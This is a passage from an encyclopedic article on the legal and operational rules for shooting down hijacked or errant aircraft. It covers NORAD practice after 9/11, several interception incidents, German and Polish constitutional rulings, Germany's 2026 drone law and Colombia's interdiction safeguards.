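This reading is uncertain for several reasons. The staff thought the rules had been written for an attack from offshore, although they found no language that excluded an attack from inside the country. A separate instruction from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs left peacetime operations inside the United States to rules made case by case. The staff had not yet seen the transcript of the Pentagon's conference call, and censors have removed parts of the paper.

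In its final report, the Commission said NORAD's commanders might have ordered a shootdown without hearing from Cheney, but thought it unlikely. Rules that arguably allow a shootdown are not much help if officers believe they must still ask permission.

### Early accounts that do not fit

NORAD officials told the 9/11 Commission in May 2003 that the sector had learned of United 93's hijacking at 9:16 and of American 77's at 9:24. Those times would have given the military 47 minutes to respond to United 93 and 14 to respond to American 77. But at 9:16 United 93 was still flying normally. The Commission's *Staff Statement 17* traced the 9:24 notice to the false report about American 11, whose tail number appears in the sector's log. According to Jones, Eberhart acknowledged in March 2004 that the Commission's timeline was accurate.

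*The Return of NORAD* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2002) reported that F-16s near Washington could have intercepted United 93 and that their pilots had permission to shoot, which "came directly from President Bush". The 9/11 Commission's evidence contradicts both claims. The Langley pilots did not know where the plane was, and seven minutes after it crashed they were still under orders not to shoot.

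The magazine also quoted a television interview of 16 September in which Cheney said that pilots had been authorized to "take them out". He may well have believed this was true of the pilots over Washington, since he had told Rumsfeld the same thing during the attacks. If asked whether the pilots had permission, the people at the top would have sincerely given the wrong answer.

### Whether standing authority would have helped

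The authority to order a shootdown without asking, which the government granted to generals later that month, could not have saved the World Trade Center or the Pentagon. The Otis fighters were still on the ground when American 11 crashed. Fox thought that even if the FAA had reported United 175's position at 8:53, the fighters would "barely" have reached New York, and their radar could hardly have picked out an airliner among the buildings. An officer also would not have recognized the need to shoot, because while American 11 was in the air, most of the controllers who knew about the hijacking thought it might land at Kennedy airport or head for Cuba.

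United 93 is the one case where advance authority could have mattered. The Commission estimated that the plane would have reached Washington between 10:13 and 10:23 if the passengers had not intervened. Starting at 10:07, the sector would have had 6 to 16 minutes to find the plane, get permission, pass on the order and guide the fighters to it, and the pilots would have had to authenticate the order and fire in that same time. Permission did not reach the sector until 10:31, at least 8 minutes after the plane would have arrived.

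Standing authority would have removed that delay, but the sector still would not have known where the plane was, and the pilots still would not have known they were looking for an airliner. Earlier notice would have helped more. FAA headquarters knew about the hijacking at 9:34, at least 39 minutes before United 93 could have reached Washington. With that much notice, a sector commander with standing authority might have stopped the plane, and even the slower process of going through the White House might have produced an order.

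The same authority would have applied to the morning's false alarms. The sector sent fighters after Delta 1989, a flight from Boston that controllers suspected only because it resembled the two planes that had hit New York. It had not been hijacked, its transponder stayed on, and it landed safely in Cleveland.

At about 10:30, people in the shelter heard that another hijacked plane was 5 to 10 miles away. Cheney thought he had a minute or two and again authorized fighters to shoot. Stephen Hadley, the deputy national security adviser, told participants in the Pentagon conference that the vice president's guidance was "we need to take them out". The aircraft was a medical helicopter, and the Langley pilots overhead had no permission to fire at it. If they had, the lives of the people on board would have depended on a pilot taking the time to identify the helicopter before firing.

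## Standing US rules for hijacked aircraft since 2001

Later in September 2001, the Pentagon disclosed that two Air Force generals could now order the military to shoot down a civilian airliner that appeared to threaten an American city. A report from that month, available from Fox News (2015), names them. Major General Larry Arnold, who had launched the Otis fighters before he had permission, held the authority for the 48 contiguous states, and Lieutenant General Norton Schwartz held it for Alaska. Neither region included Hawaii, whose alert fighters come under the Pacific command rather than NORAD.

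*Generals now able to down airplanes*, in the Indiana Daily Student, reports that a White House spokesman promised every attempt would be made to follow the chain of command from the president down. A NORAD spokesman said the generals could act without consulting the president, the secretary of defense or other superiors only as a last resort and if there was not enough time. The generals could therefore act alone only when an airliner posed a threat and there was too little time to consult. As in Eisenhower's instructions, the officer who might give the order also judged whether he had time to call.

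The White House spokesman added that the plane would have to be "headed nose down" and endangering Americans. Taken literally, this would make the authority almost useless, because an airliner already diving at a building is seconds from hitting it, and the wreckage would fall on the same neighborhood. He may have been trying to reassure the public rather than describe the rule. A reporter asked Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld about passengers who might be fighting the hijackers, as those on United 93 had, when the order came. Rumsfeld said the rules took such points into account but refused to give details.

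### From two generals to engagement authorities

The air-defense mission, Operation Noble Eagle, grew quickly. According to *Operation Noble Eagle and the Use of Combat Air Patrols* (Reents 2008), the continental United States had 14 fighters on alert at seven bases on the morning of September 11, 2001, and 30 alert bases by 2002. Other fighters patrolled over major cities.

More officials also received the authority. *Plane That Caused Capitol Evacuation Nearly Shot Down* (Hsu, 2004), a Washington Post article, listed the secretary of defense, his deputy, and the commanders of NORAD and its continental region. By 2013, *Noble Eagle Flies On* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2013) reported that "engagement authorities" at regional air defense centers could make the decision. Steven Armstrong, NORAD's chief of North American air defense operations, told the magazine that the decision no longer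 rested with the highest levels of government. He may have meant that these officers no longer had to try to reach the secretary of defense, or only that they could act when a call failed, and the published rules do not make clear which.

Pilots do not normally decide whether to fire. Armstrong called them the "eyes and ears" of the engagement authority, who needs them to describe the intruder. They may fire only on an order, or in self-defense if attacked. This removes the discretion that General Wherley's "weapons free" order gave pilots on September 11.

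General Ralph Eberhart, who still commanded NORAD two years after the attacks, described other safeguards in CBS News' *Preparing For The Unthinkable*. The rules allowed an order to fire only if nothing else could prevent an attack on the ground. The order also needed authentication, so that nobody could give it just by claiming over the radio to be the president. Commanders, pilots and missile crews practiced at least twice a week.

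Eberhart worried more that his people would be "trigger hesitant" than trigger happy, though he had never heard of a pilot or missile operator hesitating. He had only drills and psychological screening to judge by, since nobody had yet received a real order to fire on an airliner. Drills can show whether an order arrives quickly and whether a pilot checks its authenticity, but they are much weaker evidence of whether the pilot would fire with passengers visible in the windows.

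Armstrong said the mission's execution order specifically states that the operation is open-ended. An authority that began as an emergency measure can therefore continue without anyone having to renew the operation it serves.

### How an interception works

The procedures around Washington are the best documented. An outer identification zone surrounds the city's three main airports, and an inner zone extending about 15 miles from the center bars most private flights. Public testimony and interviews describe roughly this sequence:

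1. Radar shows an aircraft that is breaking the rules. In the outer zone a pilot must file a flight plan, stay in radio contact and transmit a code unique to that flight. An aircraft that does not becomes a "track of interest".
2. Controllers try to reach the pilot by radio, while the air defense sector in Rome, New York, studies the plane's heading, altitude and speed. The agencies share what they know on an open conference line, the Domestic Events Network. The military also convenes a classified call, with its own procedures for making a decision.
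3. If doubt remains, pilots go to their aircraft and wait for an order to take off. NORAD may send a Coast Guard helicopter after a small plane, because an F-16 has trouble flying slowly enough to stay beside it.
4. The interceptors identify the plane by eye and try to contact its pilot by radio or hand signals. They report what they see to the engagement authority.
5. If the plane keeps coming, the fighters can drop flares or perform a "head-butt", a close pass in front of its nose.
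6. The engagement authority judges what the pilot intends and whether anything short of firing could stop the plane. If he decides to fire, he sends an authenticated order. Washington also has ground-based missiles, but an official told Hsu in 2004 that the process for firing them was more complex and needed refinement.

Nearly every case ends before the last step, often with an escort to an airfield and questions from federal officers.

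*Controlling Restricted Airspace* (2005), the record of a July 2005 hearing of the House Committee on Government Reform, shows how disorganized the early steps could be. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, found seven main agencies responding at once under their own procedures, with no common definition of an airspace violation and nobody in charge of the whole process. Auditors who observed the conference line noted "a lot of shouting". The Defense and Homeland Security departments opposed putting one agency in charge, largely because they wanted to keep command of their own forces.

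Figures from the same hearing indicate how often the alarm is false. Between January 2003 and mid-July 2005, officials counted 3,495 incursions in the Washington area and launched or diverted aircraft in 655 of them, about one in five. Armstrong said in 2013 that the operation had never encountered a real attempt to use a plane as a weapon.

If an event has not occurred in *n* independent cases, a common rule of thumb is that its probability is at most about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. For 3,495 incursions, that limit is less than one in a thousand. An officer who sees a new intruder should therefore start by strongly presuming that its pilot is lost or has a broken radio. The presumption weakens if the plane ignores warnings and keeps heading for the White House, and a terrorist could exploit it by imitating a lost pilot. But because hostile intruders are so rare, even a fairly accurate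 test for hostile intent would mostly flag innocent people.

### The Kentucky governor's plane, June 2004

On 9 June 2004 Governor Ernie Fletcher of Kentucky was flying to Washington for President Reagan's funeral ceremonies in a twin-engine Beechcraft King Air with a broken transponder. According to Hsu's reconstruction, the pilot reported the fault to FAA controllers at 2:56 p.m. The FAA did not tell the military or the security agencies, which used separate radar displays. At 4:24 p.m. those displays showed an unidentified aircraft entering restricted airspace at about 240 miles an hour.

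By 4:31 the plane was a minute or two from downtown, and officials ordered the Capitol evacuated. Eberhart was on the phone, ready to order an F-16 to fire. Three minutes later, as the plane made its final approach to Reagan National Airport, the FAA told the air defenders that it was in contact with the pilot.

Hsu's sources said Eberhart held back because the fighter pilot could not see the plane through cloud. If so, the rules or Eberhart's own caution protected Fletcher, because the general would not fire at an unidentified target. But CBS News reported that the patrolling aircraft never got into position to shoot the plane down, in which case an order would have made no difference. One official put the chance of a successful shot at "50-50".

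According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the pilot had kept in continuous contact with the FAA and flown his assigned route. AVweb, an aviation news site, reported that a civilian contractor had missed the tags controllers had attached by hand to the plane's radar image. The FAA, which had failed to pass on word of the United 93 hijacking, this time failed to pass on that a plane was harmless, though it had almost an hour and a half to do so before the alarm began. According to Fox News, an FAA official later told Congress that everyone monitoring flights into Washington now had the same radar information.

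### The Cessna 150, May 2005

The next serious scare, on 11 May 2005, tested that repair. A Cessna 150, a two-seat propeller plane, strayed toward Washington from Pennsylvania with a student pilot flying and a licensed pilot, who was lost, beside him. *The May 11 Incident That Led to the Evacuation* (Cirillo, 2005) gives the FAA's account to the Senate. Officials noticed the plane at 11:28 a.m., about 44 miles northeast of Reagan National. It first flew along the edge of the outer zone, so they watched it without sending aircraft to intercept it. When it turned south, a customs helicopter, a customs jet and two F-16s took off.

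The helicopter reached the Cessna about 10 miles north of the Capitol, and its crew signaled to the pilots without success. At noon the Defense Department authorized flares, which the F-16s dropped when the plane was 6.7 miles from the airport. The White House and the Capitol were evacuated. The Cessna's pilots finally answered the customs jet on an emergency frequency and turned west. One of the F-16 pilots said afterward that he had been prepared to use force (Miles, 2005, *Pilot involved in D.C. intercept confident in security network*).

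Officials disagree about how close he came to doing so. Two unnamed federal officials, quoted in HeraldNet's *Rumsfeld OK'd shooting errant plane, officials say* (2005), said Rumsfeld had authorized a shootdown if necessary. The plane got within three miles of the White House, and one official said it was "15 to 20 seconds" from destruction. A Pentagon spokesperson denied this in AVweb's *Incursion Pilot Loses Certificate*, saying that nobody had asked Rumsfeld for permission and that the situation had not required his involvement. The denial is on the record, but the Pentagon had a reason to play down how close it came to shooting down two lost hobby pilots. Both sides could also be partly right if a general with delegated authority was preparing to decide.

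The unnamed officials also said that the military never deemed the Cessna hostile. If it was nonetheless seconds from being shot down, its distance from the White House mattered at least as much as any judgment about its pilots' intentions.

In 2001 the White House had promised to make every attempt to consult officials from the president down. But President Bush did not learn of the 2005 incident until it was over, according to a congressman at the July hearing, even though fighters had dropped flares near the capital and the military may have been discussing whether to fire.

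The Cessna was slow, which gave everyone time to respond. The table shows how long an aircraft would take to reach a target from three distances: the Cessna's distance when officials noticed it, the edge of the inner zone as Hsu gives it, and the Cessna's distance when the F-16s dropped their flares.

| Distance to target | Cessna, 100 mph | King Air, 240 mph | Fast airliner, 500 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
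| 44 miles | 26 minutes | 11 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 16 miles | 10 minutes | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 6.7 miles | 4 minutes | 1 minute 40 seconds | 48 seconds |

In 2004 the standard time for fighters to take off from ground alert was 15 minutes. An airliner that first aroused suspicion 44 miles from its target would reach it before the fighters took off, even if a general gave the order immediately. Delegated authority can help in that case only if fighters are already in the air or missile crews on the ground are ready to fire.

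Constant patrols would shorten the response time, but Reents, an Air Force major, thought they were no longer worth the money. By 2005 the whole operation had cost the Defense Department more than $27 billion. Reents argued that better airline security had reduced the danger, and that fighters on ground alert and ground-based defenses would be enough. His proposal makes early warning more important, because fighters on the ground need more warning than those already in the air.

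### The unresponsive jet of June 2023

On 4 June 2023 a Cessna Citation business jet left Tennessee for Long Island with a pilot and three passengers. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025), the pilot stopped answering controllers at 1:28 p.m. The jet climbed to 34,000 feet, passed over its destination at 2:32 and turned southwest on a course that took it over Washington.

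Fighters reached it at about 3:20. Their pilots saw someone slumped across the cockpit and no movement in the cabin. Nobody reacted to radio calls, maneuvers or flares. About two minutes later the jet went into a spiral and crashed near Montebello, Virginia, killing all four people aboard. The NTSB concluded that the pilot was incapacitated because the cabin had lost pressure, and that the autopilot had probably been flying the plane.

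One of the looser conditions from September 11 allowed firing on a plane heading for Washington if it did not respond. That condition would have allowed firing on this jet, whose pilot could not have obeyed any warning. The fighter pilots' description of the cockpit was strong evidence against an attack, and the engagement authority needs them to provide this kind of information. The jet's steady course and altitude were also evidence against an attack.

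It is harder to establish why the fighters did not fire. Michigan Public (2023) listed missiles among the military's options that afternoon, but the NTSB was investigating the crash and does not record whether anyone considered using them. The fighters also caught up with the jet too late to protect Washington if the pilot had meant to attack it, even though controllers had been unable to reach him for almost two hours. Montebello is about 130 miles southwest of the capital, so by the NTSB's times the jet had already passed the city when the fighters reached it.

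### Secrecy, and responsibility across borders

American forces are not known to have shot down an airliner under these rules. A congressman confirmed at the July 2005 hearing that the military had not yet had to shoot down an aircraft, and none of the three planes described here was fired on. The objects that fighters destroyed in February 2023 were not airliners.

The government has been more open about this authority than it was about Eisenhower's nuclear instructions. It announced within weeks that the authority existed and named the generals who held it. But the rules of engagement and the procedures for the military's conference calls are classified. In 2001 NORAD would not describe a situation in which a general might act alone, because that would reveal too much about its plans. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how close a plane may come before an officer may fire, or what evidence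 of hostile intent is enough.

Even less information is public about Canada, where a separate NORAD region directs air defense. NORAD's public description of Noble Eagle does not identify who in Canada could order an airliner shot down.

NORAD has practiced passing responsibility for a hijacked plane to Russia. In a 2013 exercise, Canadian fighters intercepted a mock hijacked airliner over Alaska and handed it to Russian fighters at the edge of American airspace. The two sides then repeated the exercise in the other direction. In a real hijacking, the decision to fire would presumably pass from one government to the other along with the escort, and the plane could then come under a different set of secret rules.

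## Germany's 2006 ruling against shooting down hijacked airliners

The United States let generals order an airliner shot down when there was no time to consult. Germany gave that decision to its defense minister under a law that took effect in January 2005. On 15 February 2006, the Federal Constitutional Court declared that part of the law void, holding that no statute may authorize the state to kill innocent people aboard a hijacked plane.

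The law was a response to the attacks of September 11 and to an incident in Frankfurt on 5 January 2003, which the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* describes. An armed man seized a small plane, circled over the banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank unless he got a telephone call to the United States. Police cleared the high-rises while two fighter jets and a police helicopter monitored him. After about half an hour, officials realized he was confused and acting alone. He got his call, landed and did not resist arrest. According to *Aerial Security Law*, a case note on the judgment, the government cited both events a year later when it proposed a law to clarify who was responsible and speed up decisions.

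### What section 14(3) allowed

Section 14(3) of the Aviation Security Act allowed the armed forces to shoot down a plane only at the end of a sequence:

1. Fighter pilots had to observe the aircraft and try to warn and reroute it.
2. If that failed, they could force it off course, force it to land, threaten to fire or fire warning shots. The measure they chose had to be proportionate.
3. If none of this could prevent a disaster, they could shoot. The circumstances had to show that someone meant to use the aircraft to kill people, and shooting had to be the only way to avert the danger.

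Only the defense minister, or the cabinet member standing in for him, could give the order to shoot. Deploying the armed forces was a separate decision. If the threatened disaster affected more than one of Germany's states, the whole cabinet made that decision in consultation with those states. When the cabinet could not decide in time, the defense minister could do so in consultation with the interior minister and obtain the cabinet's decision afterward. The drafters expected that the defense minister would normally have to decide this way.

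Four lawyers, a patent attorney and a flight captain challenged the law. One of them was Burkhard Hirsch, a former vice president of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament. They flew often, and the court thought it unreasonable to make them wait until they were victims of a shootdown to challenge the law.

### Soldiers, police and the rules for disasters

The court first held that the federal government had no power to use military weapons in this way. In Germany the states run the police. Under the constitution, the Basic Law, the armed forces may act inside the country only where the text expressly allows it. The government relied on Article 35, which lets soldiers help the police after a natural disaster or an especially grave accident.

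The article's history did not support reading it to include missiles. In *Human Dignity and the Downing of Aircraft*, a commentary from the same year, law professor Lepsius explains that parliament added the relevant clauses in 1968, after soldiers had helped Hamburg during the 1962 floods. Some supporters of the law had also argued that stopping a terrorist attack counted as national defense, for which the armed forces need no further permission. But the court kept to the traditional meaning of defense, which is resisting a military attack.

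The Federal Constitutional Court accepted that a deliberate crash could be a grave accident and that the state need not wait for the impact. But it explained in its press release, *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006), that soldiers who help the police cannot bring weapons of a completely different kind from those the police have.

The judges found a second defect in the law's procedure for sending in the armed forces in an emergency. When a disaster crosses state borders, Article 35 leaves that decision to the federal government, which means the chancellor and all the ministers. A hijacking would almost never leave time for them to meet, so one minister would regularly decide in their place. The judges took this lack of time as a sign that Article 35 was not meant for shootdowns.

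Parliament could have overcome this first ground by amending the Basic Law, but the second ground rests on the guarantee of human dignity, which Parliament cannot remove by amendment.

### The dignity argument

The court's reasoning about the people on board can be set out in five steps:

1. Parliament may limit the right to life by statute, but any such statute must respect human dignity, which the Basic Law makes inviolable.
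2. The state violates a person's dignity when it treats that person as a mere object. Everyone has the same dignity, however long they have left to live.
3. The passengers and crew of a hijacked plane are helpless. They cannot escape, and they cannot do anything to avert the state's decision to shoot.
4. By shooting, the state alone decides that they will die, and it kills them as a means of saving others.
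5. It therefore treats them as objects, although they are victims of a crime and it owes them protection. No statute can make this lawful.

The judges then rejected the arguments for an exception. One was that people who board a plane accept that the state may shoot it down if hijackers take it over. The court called this an "entirely preposterous fiction". Another was that the passengers had become part of the weapon, which the court thought denied that they were human beings at all.

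The court rejected the more serious argument that the passengers were doomed anyway. It said that a life with minutes left has the same protection as any other, and that officials could rarely be sure the passengers were doomed. People on board might still do something that made shooting unnecessary, as the passengers of United 93 had done.

The court left open whether citizens might ever have to sacrifice their lives to save the state from destruction. The question did not arise under Section 14(3), because the provision dealt with crimes and disasters, including acts by mentally unstable people, and a crashed airliner would not destroy the constitutional order.

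The hardest objection was that the state also has a duty to protect people on the ground. The court agreed that, in special cases, the state may have to use a particular means of protecting life because no other would be effective. But that means must be constitutional, and the duty to protect people on the ground cannot justify killing people on the plane who have the same claim to protection.

### What officials could know

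The court also doubted that anyone could apply the law reliably. It relied on testimony from Vereinigung Cockpit, a pilots' association, and UFO, a cabin crew union. The pilots explained that interceptors can get only so close to a suspicious plane, and that their crews can see it only vaguely even in ideal weather. Any judgment about the hijackers' aims would usually remain speculative until the end. The pilots therefore feared that a minister would order the plane shot down too early.

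UFO said that a flight attendant would have to tell the cockpit what was happening in the cabin, and the cockpit would have to tell people on the ground, who would tell the minister. The situation on board could change within seconds, so the minister might make a decision based on information that was no longer true.

Better cameras or radio links could reduce this uncertainty, so it matters how much the ruling depends on it. Lepsius thinks the factual problems did a good deal to persuade the judges. But they wrote that deliberately killing innocent people under a statute was inconceivable "especially when such uncertainties exist". This implies that it would be inconceivable without them too, so a minister watching live video from the cockpit would still have had no right to give the order.

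### Aircraft with no innocent people aboard

The dignity argument does not apply to an unmanned aircraft, since nobody is on board to be treated as an object. The Federal Constitutional Court also allowed, in principle, shooting at a plane that carries only attackers. The attackers have chosen to kill and can save themselves at any moment by calling off the attack. Holding them responsible for that choice respects their dignity because it treats them as people who make decisions.

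The judges were less worried about mistakes in these cases. If the suspicion is wrong, the people flying the plane can show it by turning away or landing when the fighters warn them, so any remaining uncertainty comes from their own conduct.

This reasoning is persuasive for a pilot who understands the warning and can obey it. The pilot of the business jet that flew over Washington in 2023 was incapacitated and could not do either, and the lost pilots of the Cessna in 2005 took a long time to answer. The Frankfurt hijacker was an attacker and apparently alone, so the dignity argument did not rule out shooting him down, but he was also confused and harmed nobody. He was flying over a city center, and the court noted that the state should not shoot when falling wreckage is certain to hurt people in a densely populated area.

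Despite these distinctions, the court struck down the whole provision. The federal government had no power to use military weapons, so it could not shoot at an empty aircraft either.

### Objections and replies

The claim that the state uses the passengers' deaths as a means is disputable. A fighter pilot wants to stop the plane, and the missile would work just as well if there were no passengers aboard. Their deaths are a foreseen side effect, much like the deaths of civilians near a military target. Lepsius's reading of the judgment suggests the reply that the law turned the passengers into things merely by counting their deaths in advance as unavoidable damage for the sake of other aims. But a principle that broad would also forbid many attacks in wartime. The court ruled only on operations outside a state of war, so it did not have to explain why dignity might permit more in war.

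Other critics compare the number of deaths. Suppose that 150 people are on a plane heading for a building with 1,000 people inside. If the threat is real and nobody shoots, all 1,150 may die, whereas shooting the plane down over open country kills 150. Refusing to shoot would then lead to 1,000 more deaths without saving anyone. The court would answer that the state may not kill innocent people to reduce the number of deaths.

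A rule based only on expected deaths would have officials shoot at planes that were probably harmless. If *p* is the probability that the threat is real, the expected number of deaths without a shootdown is 1,150*p*. Shooting kills 150 people for certain, so it gives the lower expected total whenever *p* is above 150/1,150, or about 13 percent. A statute could require much more certainty, as section 14(3) did, but the pilots' testimony suggests that a minister could then seldom use it honestly.

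Otto Schily, the interior minister behind the law, argued that the state had a constitutional duty to rescue the people on the ground. Lepsius welcomed the ruling, but he could not imagine a better case for such a duty and found it remarkable that the judges discussed it only briefly. The court's answer depends on treating the duty not to kill as stronger than the duty to prevent killing. Most legal systems make a similar distinction, but someone who rejects it will think the court abandoned the people on the ground.

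Lepsius also points out that the court decided more than it had to, because the first ground was enough to void the law. He regards dignity as a last resort because it protects absolutely and leaves parliament nothing to regulate. In his words, the court denied parliament the right to make "tragic choices". But the judges had a practical reason to go further. If they had stopped at the first ground, parliament could have amended the Basic Law and passed the same provision again, and the court would have struck it down later.

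A minister could still give the order despite the ruling, and the judges expressly left open how criminal law should treat someone who did. The minister would be acting without legal authority, and neither he nor the pilot who received the order would know whether a court would later excuse them. This puts a heavy burden on both, but it also means that neither can take comfort in a statute. *Shooting Down Hijacked Aeroplanes?*, an article in *European Public Law*, ends its analysis of the ruling by questioning how far law can regulate emergencies.

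The law also might not have worked in practice. Lepsius estimates that fighters would need 15 minutes to respond to the alarm and another 15 to reach the plane, while an airliner can cross Germany in an hour. He concludes that the statute was largely symbolic. That seems too strong, since two fighters did reach the Frankfurt hijacker while officials still thought he might be a terrorist.

The law's supporters saw it as more than symbolic. Dieter Wiefelspütz, who had steered it through the Bundestag with Schily, told *Der Spiegel* that the ruling was the worst political defeat of his life, according to *Abermals Nachhilfe aus Karlsruhe*, a report on the judgment by the civil-liberties group Humanistische Union.

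### The decisions of 2012 and 2013

The states of Bavaria and Hesse had brought a separate case against the same act. It went to the court's other chamber, the Second Senate, which disagreed with the First Senate's reading of Article 35, so the two senates had to settle the matter together.

The Federal Constitutional Court (2012) decided on 3 July 2012 that Article 35 does not in principle rule out the use of military weapons. The armed forces may use them inside Germany as a last resort against an event on a catastrophic scale. The catastrophe must already have begun, and severe harm must be imminent. Threats from a crowd of demonstrators do not qualify, and an air incident does not qualify merely because the police cannot handle it.

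This removed much of the first ground for the 2006 ruling but left the second intact. Section 14(3) stayed void, and the state still could not authorize anyone to shoot down a plane with innocent people aboard.

The judges were much stricter about who decides. In a disaster that crosses state borders, only the cabinet as a whole can send in the armed forces, even in an emergency. Neither the cabinet itself nor parliament by statute may delegate this power to a single minister. The Basic Law provides substitutes for urgent cases elsewhere but not here, so the judges took the omission as deliberate.

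Justice Gaier, who had taken part in the 2006 judgment, agreed that only the cabinet could decide but dissented on the use of military weapons. He argued that a threat requiring such weapons usually leaves very little time, and that giving the decision to a slow collective body would be "simply dysfunctional". He concluded that the drafters of Article 35 cannot have had such weapons in mind. He also pointed out that the government had tried to amend the Basic Law after the 2006 judgment but had failed to win the necessary majorities, and in his view the court was now giving it what parliament had refused.

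The majority had relied on the need for an effective response to interpret Article 35 where it said nothing about weapons, but would not let that need override words that plainly gave the decision to the federal government. This reading is consistent, but Gaier was right about the practical result. The armed forces gained a power for sudden emergencies that they can use only after the whole cabinet agrees.

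In its final decision of 20 March 2013, the Second Senate of the Federal Constitutional Court struck down the defense minister's emergency power to decide for the cabinet in disasters that cross state borders (summarized in the court's *Application for judicial review submitted by Bavaria and Hesse*, 2013). It upheld the lesser measures, including forced landings and warning shots.

Fighters could still check on a plane, divert it or warn it without a cabinet decision, because this counted as technical help to air traffic control. Once officials concluded that someone intended to use the plane for an attack, the fighters became a military threat to it, and continuing the operation required a formal decision to deploy them. The table shows the legal position for manned aircraft after 2013.

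| Situation | What the armed forces could do | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Plane in difficulty, no finding of an attack | Check, divert or warn it | Air traffic control asked for help |
| Imminent disaster within one state | Force it off course or down, threaten force, fire warning shots | Defense minister |
| Imminent disaster across state borders | The same measures | The whole cabinet |
| Shootdown with innocent people aboard | Nothing | No statute could authorize it |

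The difference between the second and third rows could cause problems with a fast airliner. The plane may cross a state border within minutes, and the authority to fire a warning shot could then depend on how officials classified the danger when they first saw it.

### Poland's ruling of 2008

Poland had added a similar provision, Article 122a, to its aviation law through an amendment of 2 July 2004 (Kulesza 2008, *Zestrzelenie samolotu typu renegade a poszanowanie podstawowych praw człowieka*). The First President of the Supreme Court challenged it before the Constitutional Tribunal. According to Mieczychowska's *Commentary on Constitutional Tribunal judgment of 30 September 2008*, the question was how much freedom officials had when deciding to destroy a civil aircraft.

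The tribunal struck the article down. According to Szczepański's *The Constitutional Tribunal and terrorism*, it took the view that fighting terrorism does not justify suspending basic rights, any more than fighting organized crime or a regular war does. But the tribunal added that the state could still respond to a hijacked plane. Officials could rely on self-defense if the plane carried only attackers. If innocent people were on board, they could rely on necessity, the legal doctrine that can excuse a harmful act done to prevent a greater harm.

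The Polish judges went further than the German court, which had left the criminal question open. Under their solution, an official has no advance permission to shoot and must expect to explain afterward why the particular case left no alternative. That gives him a reason to be careful, but it is much less help to a pilot who wants to know before takeoff whether he may obey an order. And if officials could count on their justification being accepted every time, it would begin to work like the authority that the tribunal had removed.

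### Armed action against drones

Drones carry no passengers, and the court had already held in 2006 that the guarantee of human dignity does not protect unmanned aircraft. The remaining obstacle was the limit on military action inside Germany. heise online's *Government wants to allow Bundeswehr to shoot down drones* reported that the German government proposed changing the Aviation Security Act in 2025 so that the armed forces could act against drones outside military property.

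The Bundestag passed the bill unchanged on 26 February 2026, according to its *Zweites Gesetz zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (2026). Reuters' *Germany expands military powers to fight drones* (2026) attributed the change to a surge in drone sightings since Russia invaded Ukraine. It reported that the governing conservatives and Social Democrats voted for the bill, as did the far-right AfD. The Bundesrat, which represents the states, let the bill pass on 6 March by declining to send it to mediation, according to the Bundesrat's *Zweites Gesetz zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (2026).

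The police remain responsible for dealing with drones and could already ask the armed forces for help. Deutschlandfunk's *Luftsicherheitsgesetz* (2026) says that the amendment expressly lets soldiers help by shooting down unmanned aircraft if necessary. Before the amendment, the defense and interior ministers had to reach an understanding before soldiers could help prevent a disaster within one state, according to the government's bill in the Bundestag papers. Gamereactor's *Germany grants military broader powers to counter drones*, which relays a Reuters report, says that the defense ministry can now authorize operations by itself in urgent cases.

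Whether that shortcut is constitutional probably depends on how far the danger extends. The 2012 and 2013 decisions required a cabinet decision only for disasters that cross state borders, so a ministry may be able to decide alone about a drone over a single airport. Letting it decide alone about a swarm moving across several states would be much harder to reconcile with those decisions. The requirement of an imminent catastrophe could also be an obstacle, since a drone carrying explosives toward a crowded terminal would easily meet it, but one photographing a power station might not. Soldiers also need to be sure that the aircraft is unmanned, because the permission to shoot depends on it.

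The new powers did not settle who should defend German sites. Volmer (2026), in *Muss die Bundeswehr die Drohnenabwehr übernehmen?*, described the debate in August after a failed drone attack at Leipzig airport. An expert told him that the police would be overwhelmed once they faced drones guided through fiber-optic cable, if not sooner. Such drones do not depend on a radio link that could be jammed. *Beratungen über Regeln für private Drohnenabwehr* (2026) reported that by early September, after a series of sabotage attacks on companies and important facilities, the federal government was discussing further powers with the states, including rules for private drone defense.

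## Stricter shootdown procedures in Colombia and Brazil, and Peru's return to the practice

In April 2001 the Peruvian Air Force mistook a missionary plane for a drug flight and shot it down. The United States, which had been helping Peru and Colombia intercept suspected drug flights, then stopped doing so. President Álvaro Uribe of Colombia asked the United States to resume its help, and the two governments signed an agreement in April 2003. The program, called Air Bridge Denial, resumed in Colombia that August, but the United States decided not to restart it in Peru.

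The Government Accountability Office's *Drug Control* (2005) traces most of the new safeguards to faults that investigators had found in the Peruvian case. Crews in that case had skipped steps, misunderstood each other, and talked over one another on crowded radio channels. In Colombia, crews therefore got a checklist, participants took a language test every year, and safety monitors got their own satellite channel. Colombia's government also had to teach civilian pilots how to respond to an interception and what would happen if they disobeyed.

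### Colombia's checklist and safety monitors

The checklist, which GAO reprints, has 15 steps and gives the exact words for confirming them. In outline, an interception went like this:

1. Staff at the Colombian command center declared a radar track suspect if they could not match it to a legitimate flight.
2. A surveillance plane looked for the aircraft. Once the crews had found it, they tried to identify it and ordered it to land, by radio in English and Spanish or by visual signals.
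3. If it disobeyed, the interceptor's pilot asked to fire warning shots. The head of the Colombian Air Force had to approve.
4. If it still disobeyed, the pilot asked the same commander for permission to fire at it, and warned the aircraft again.
5. The interceptor began with the least fire that might persuade the pilot to land, and gave him time to obey before using more.

The White House's *Continuation of U.S. Drug Interdiction Assistance to the Government of Colombia* (2005) lists aircraft that crews could not fire on except in self-defense. These included aircraft that were on legitimate flight plans, appeared to be hijacked, or had a pilot who appeared to be incapacitated. The last exclusion would have protected the unresponsive jet that flew over Washington in 2023. If any participant had reason to believe that innocent people were on board, the aircraft no longer counted as a trafficking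 flight. Crews could legally fire warning shots only inside special zones, which Colombia drew away from heavily populated areas.

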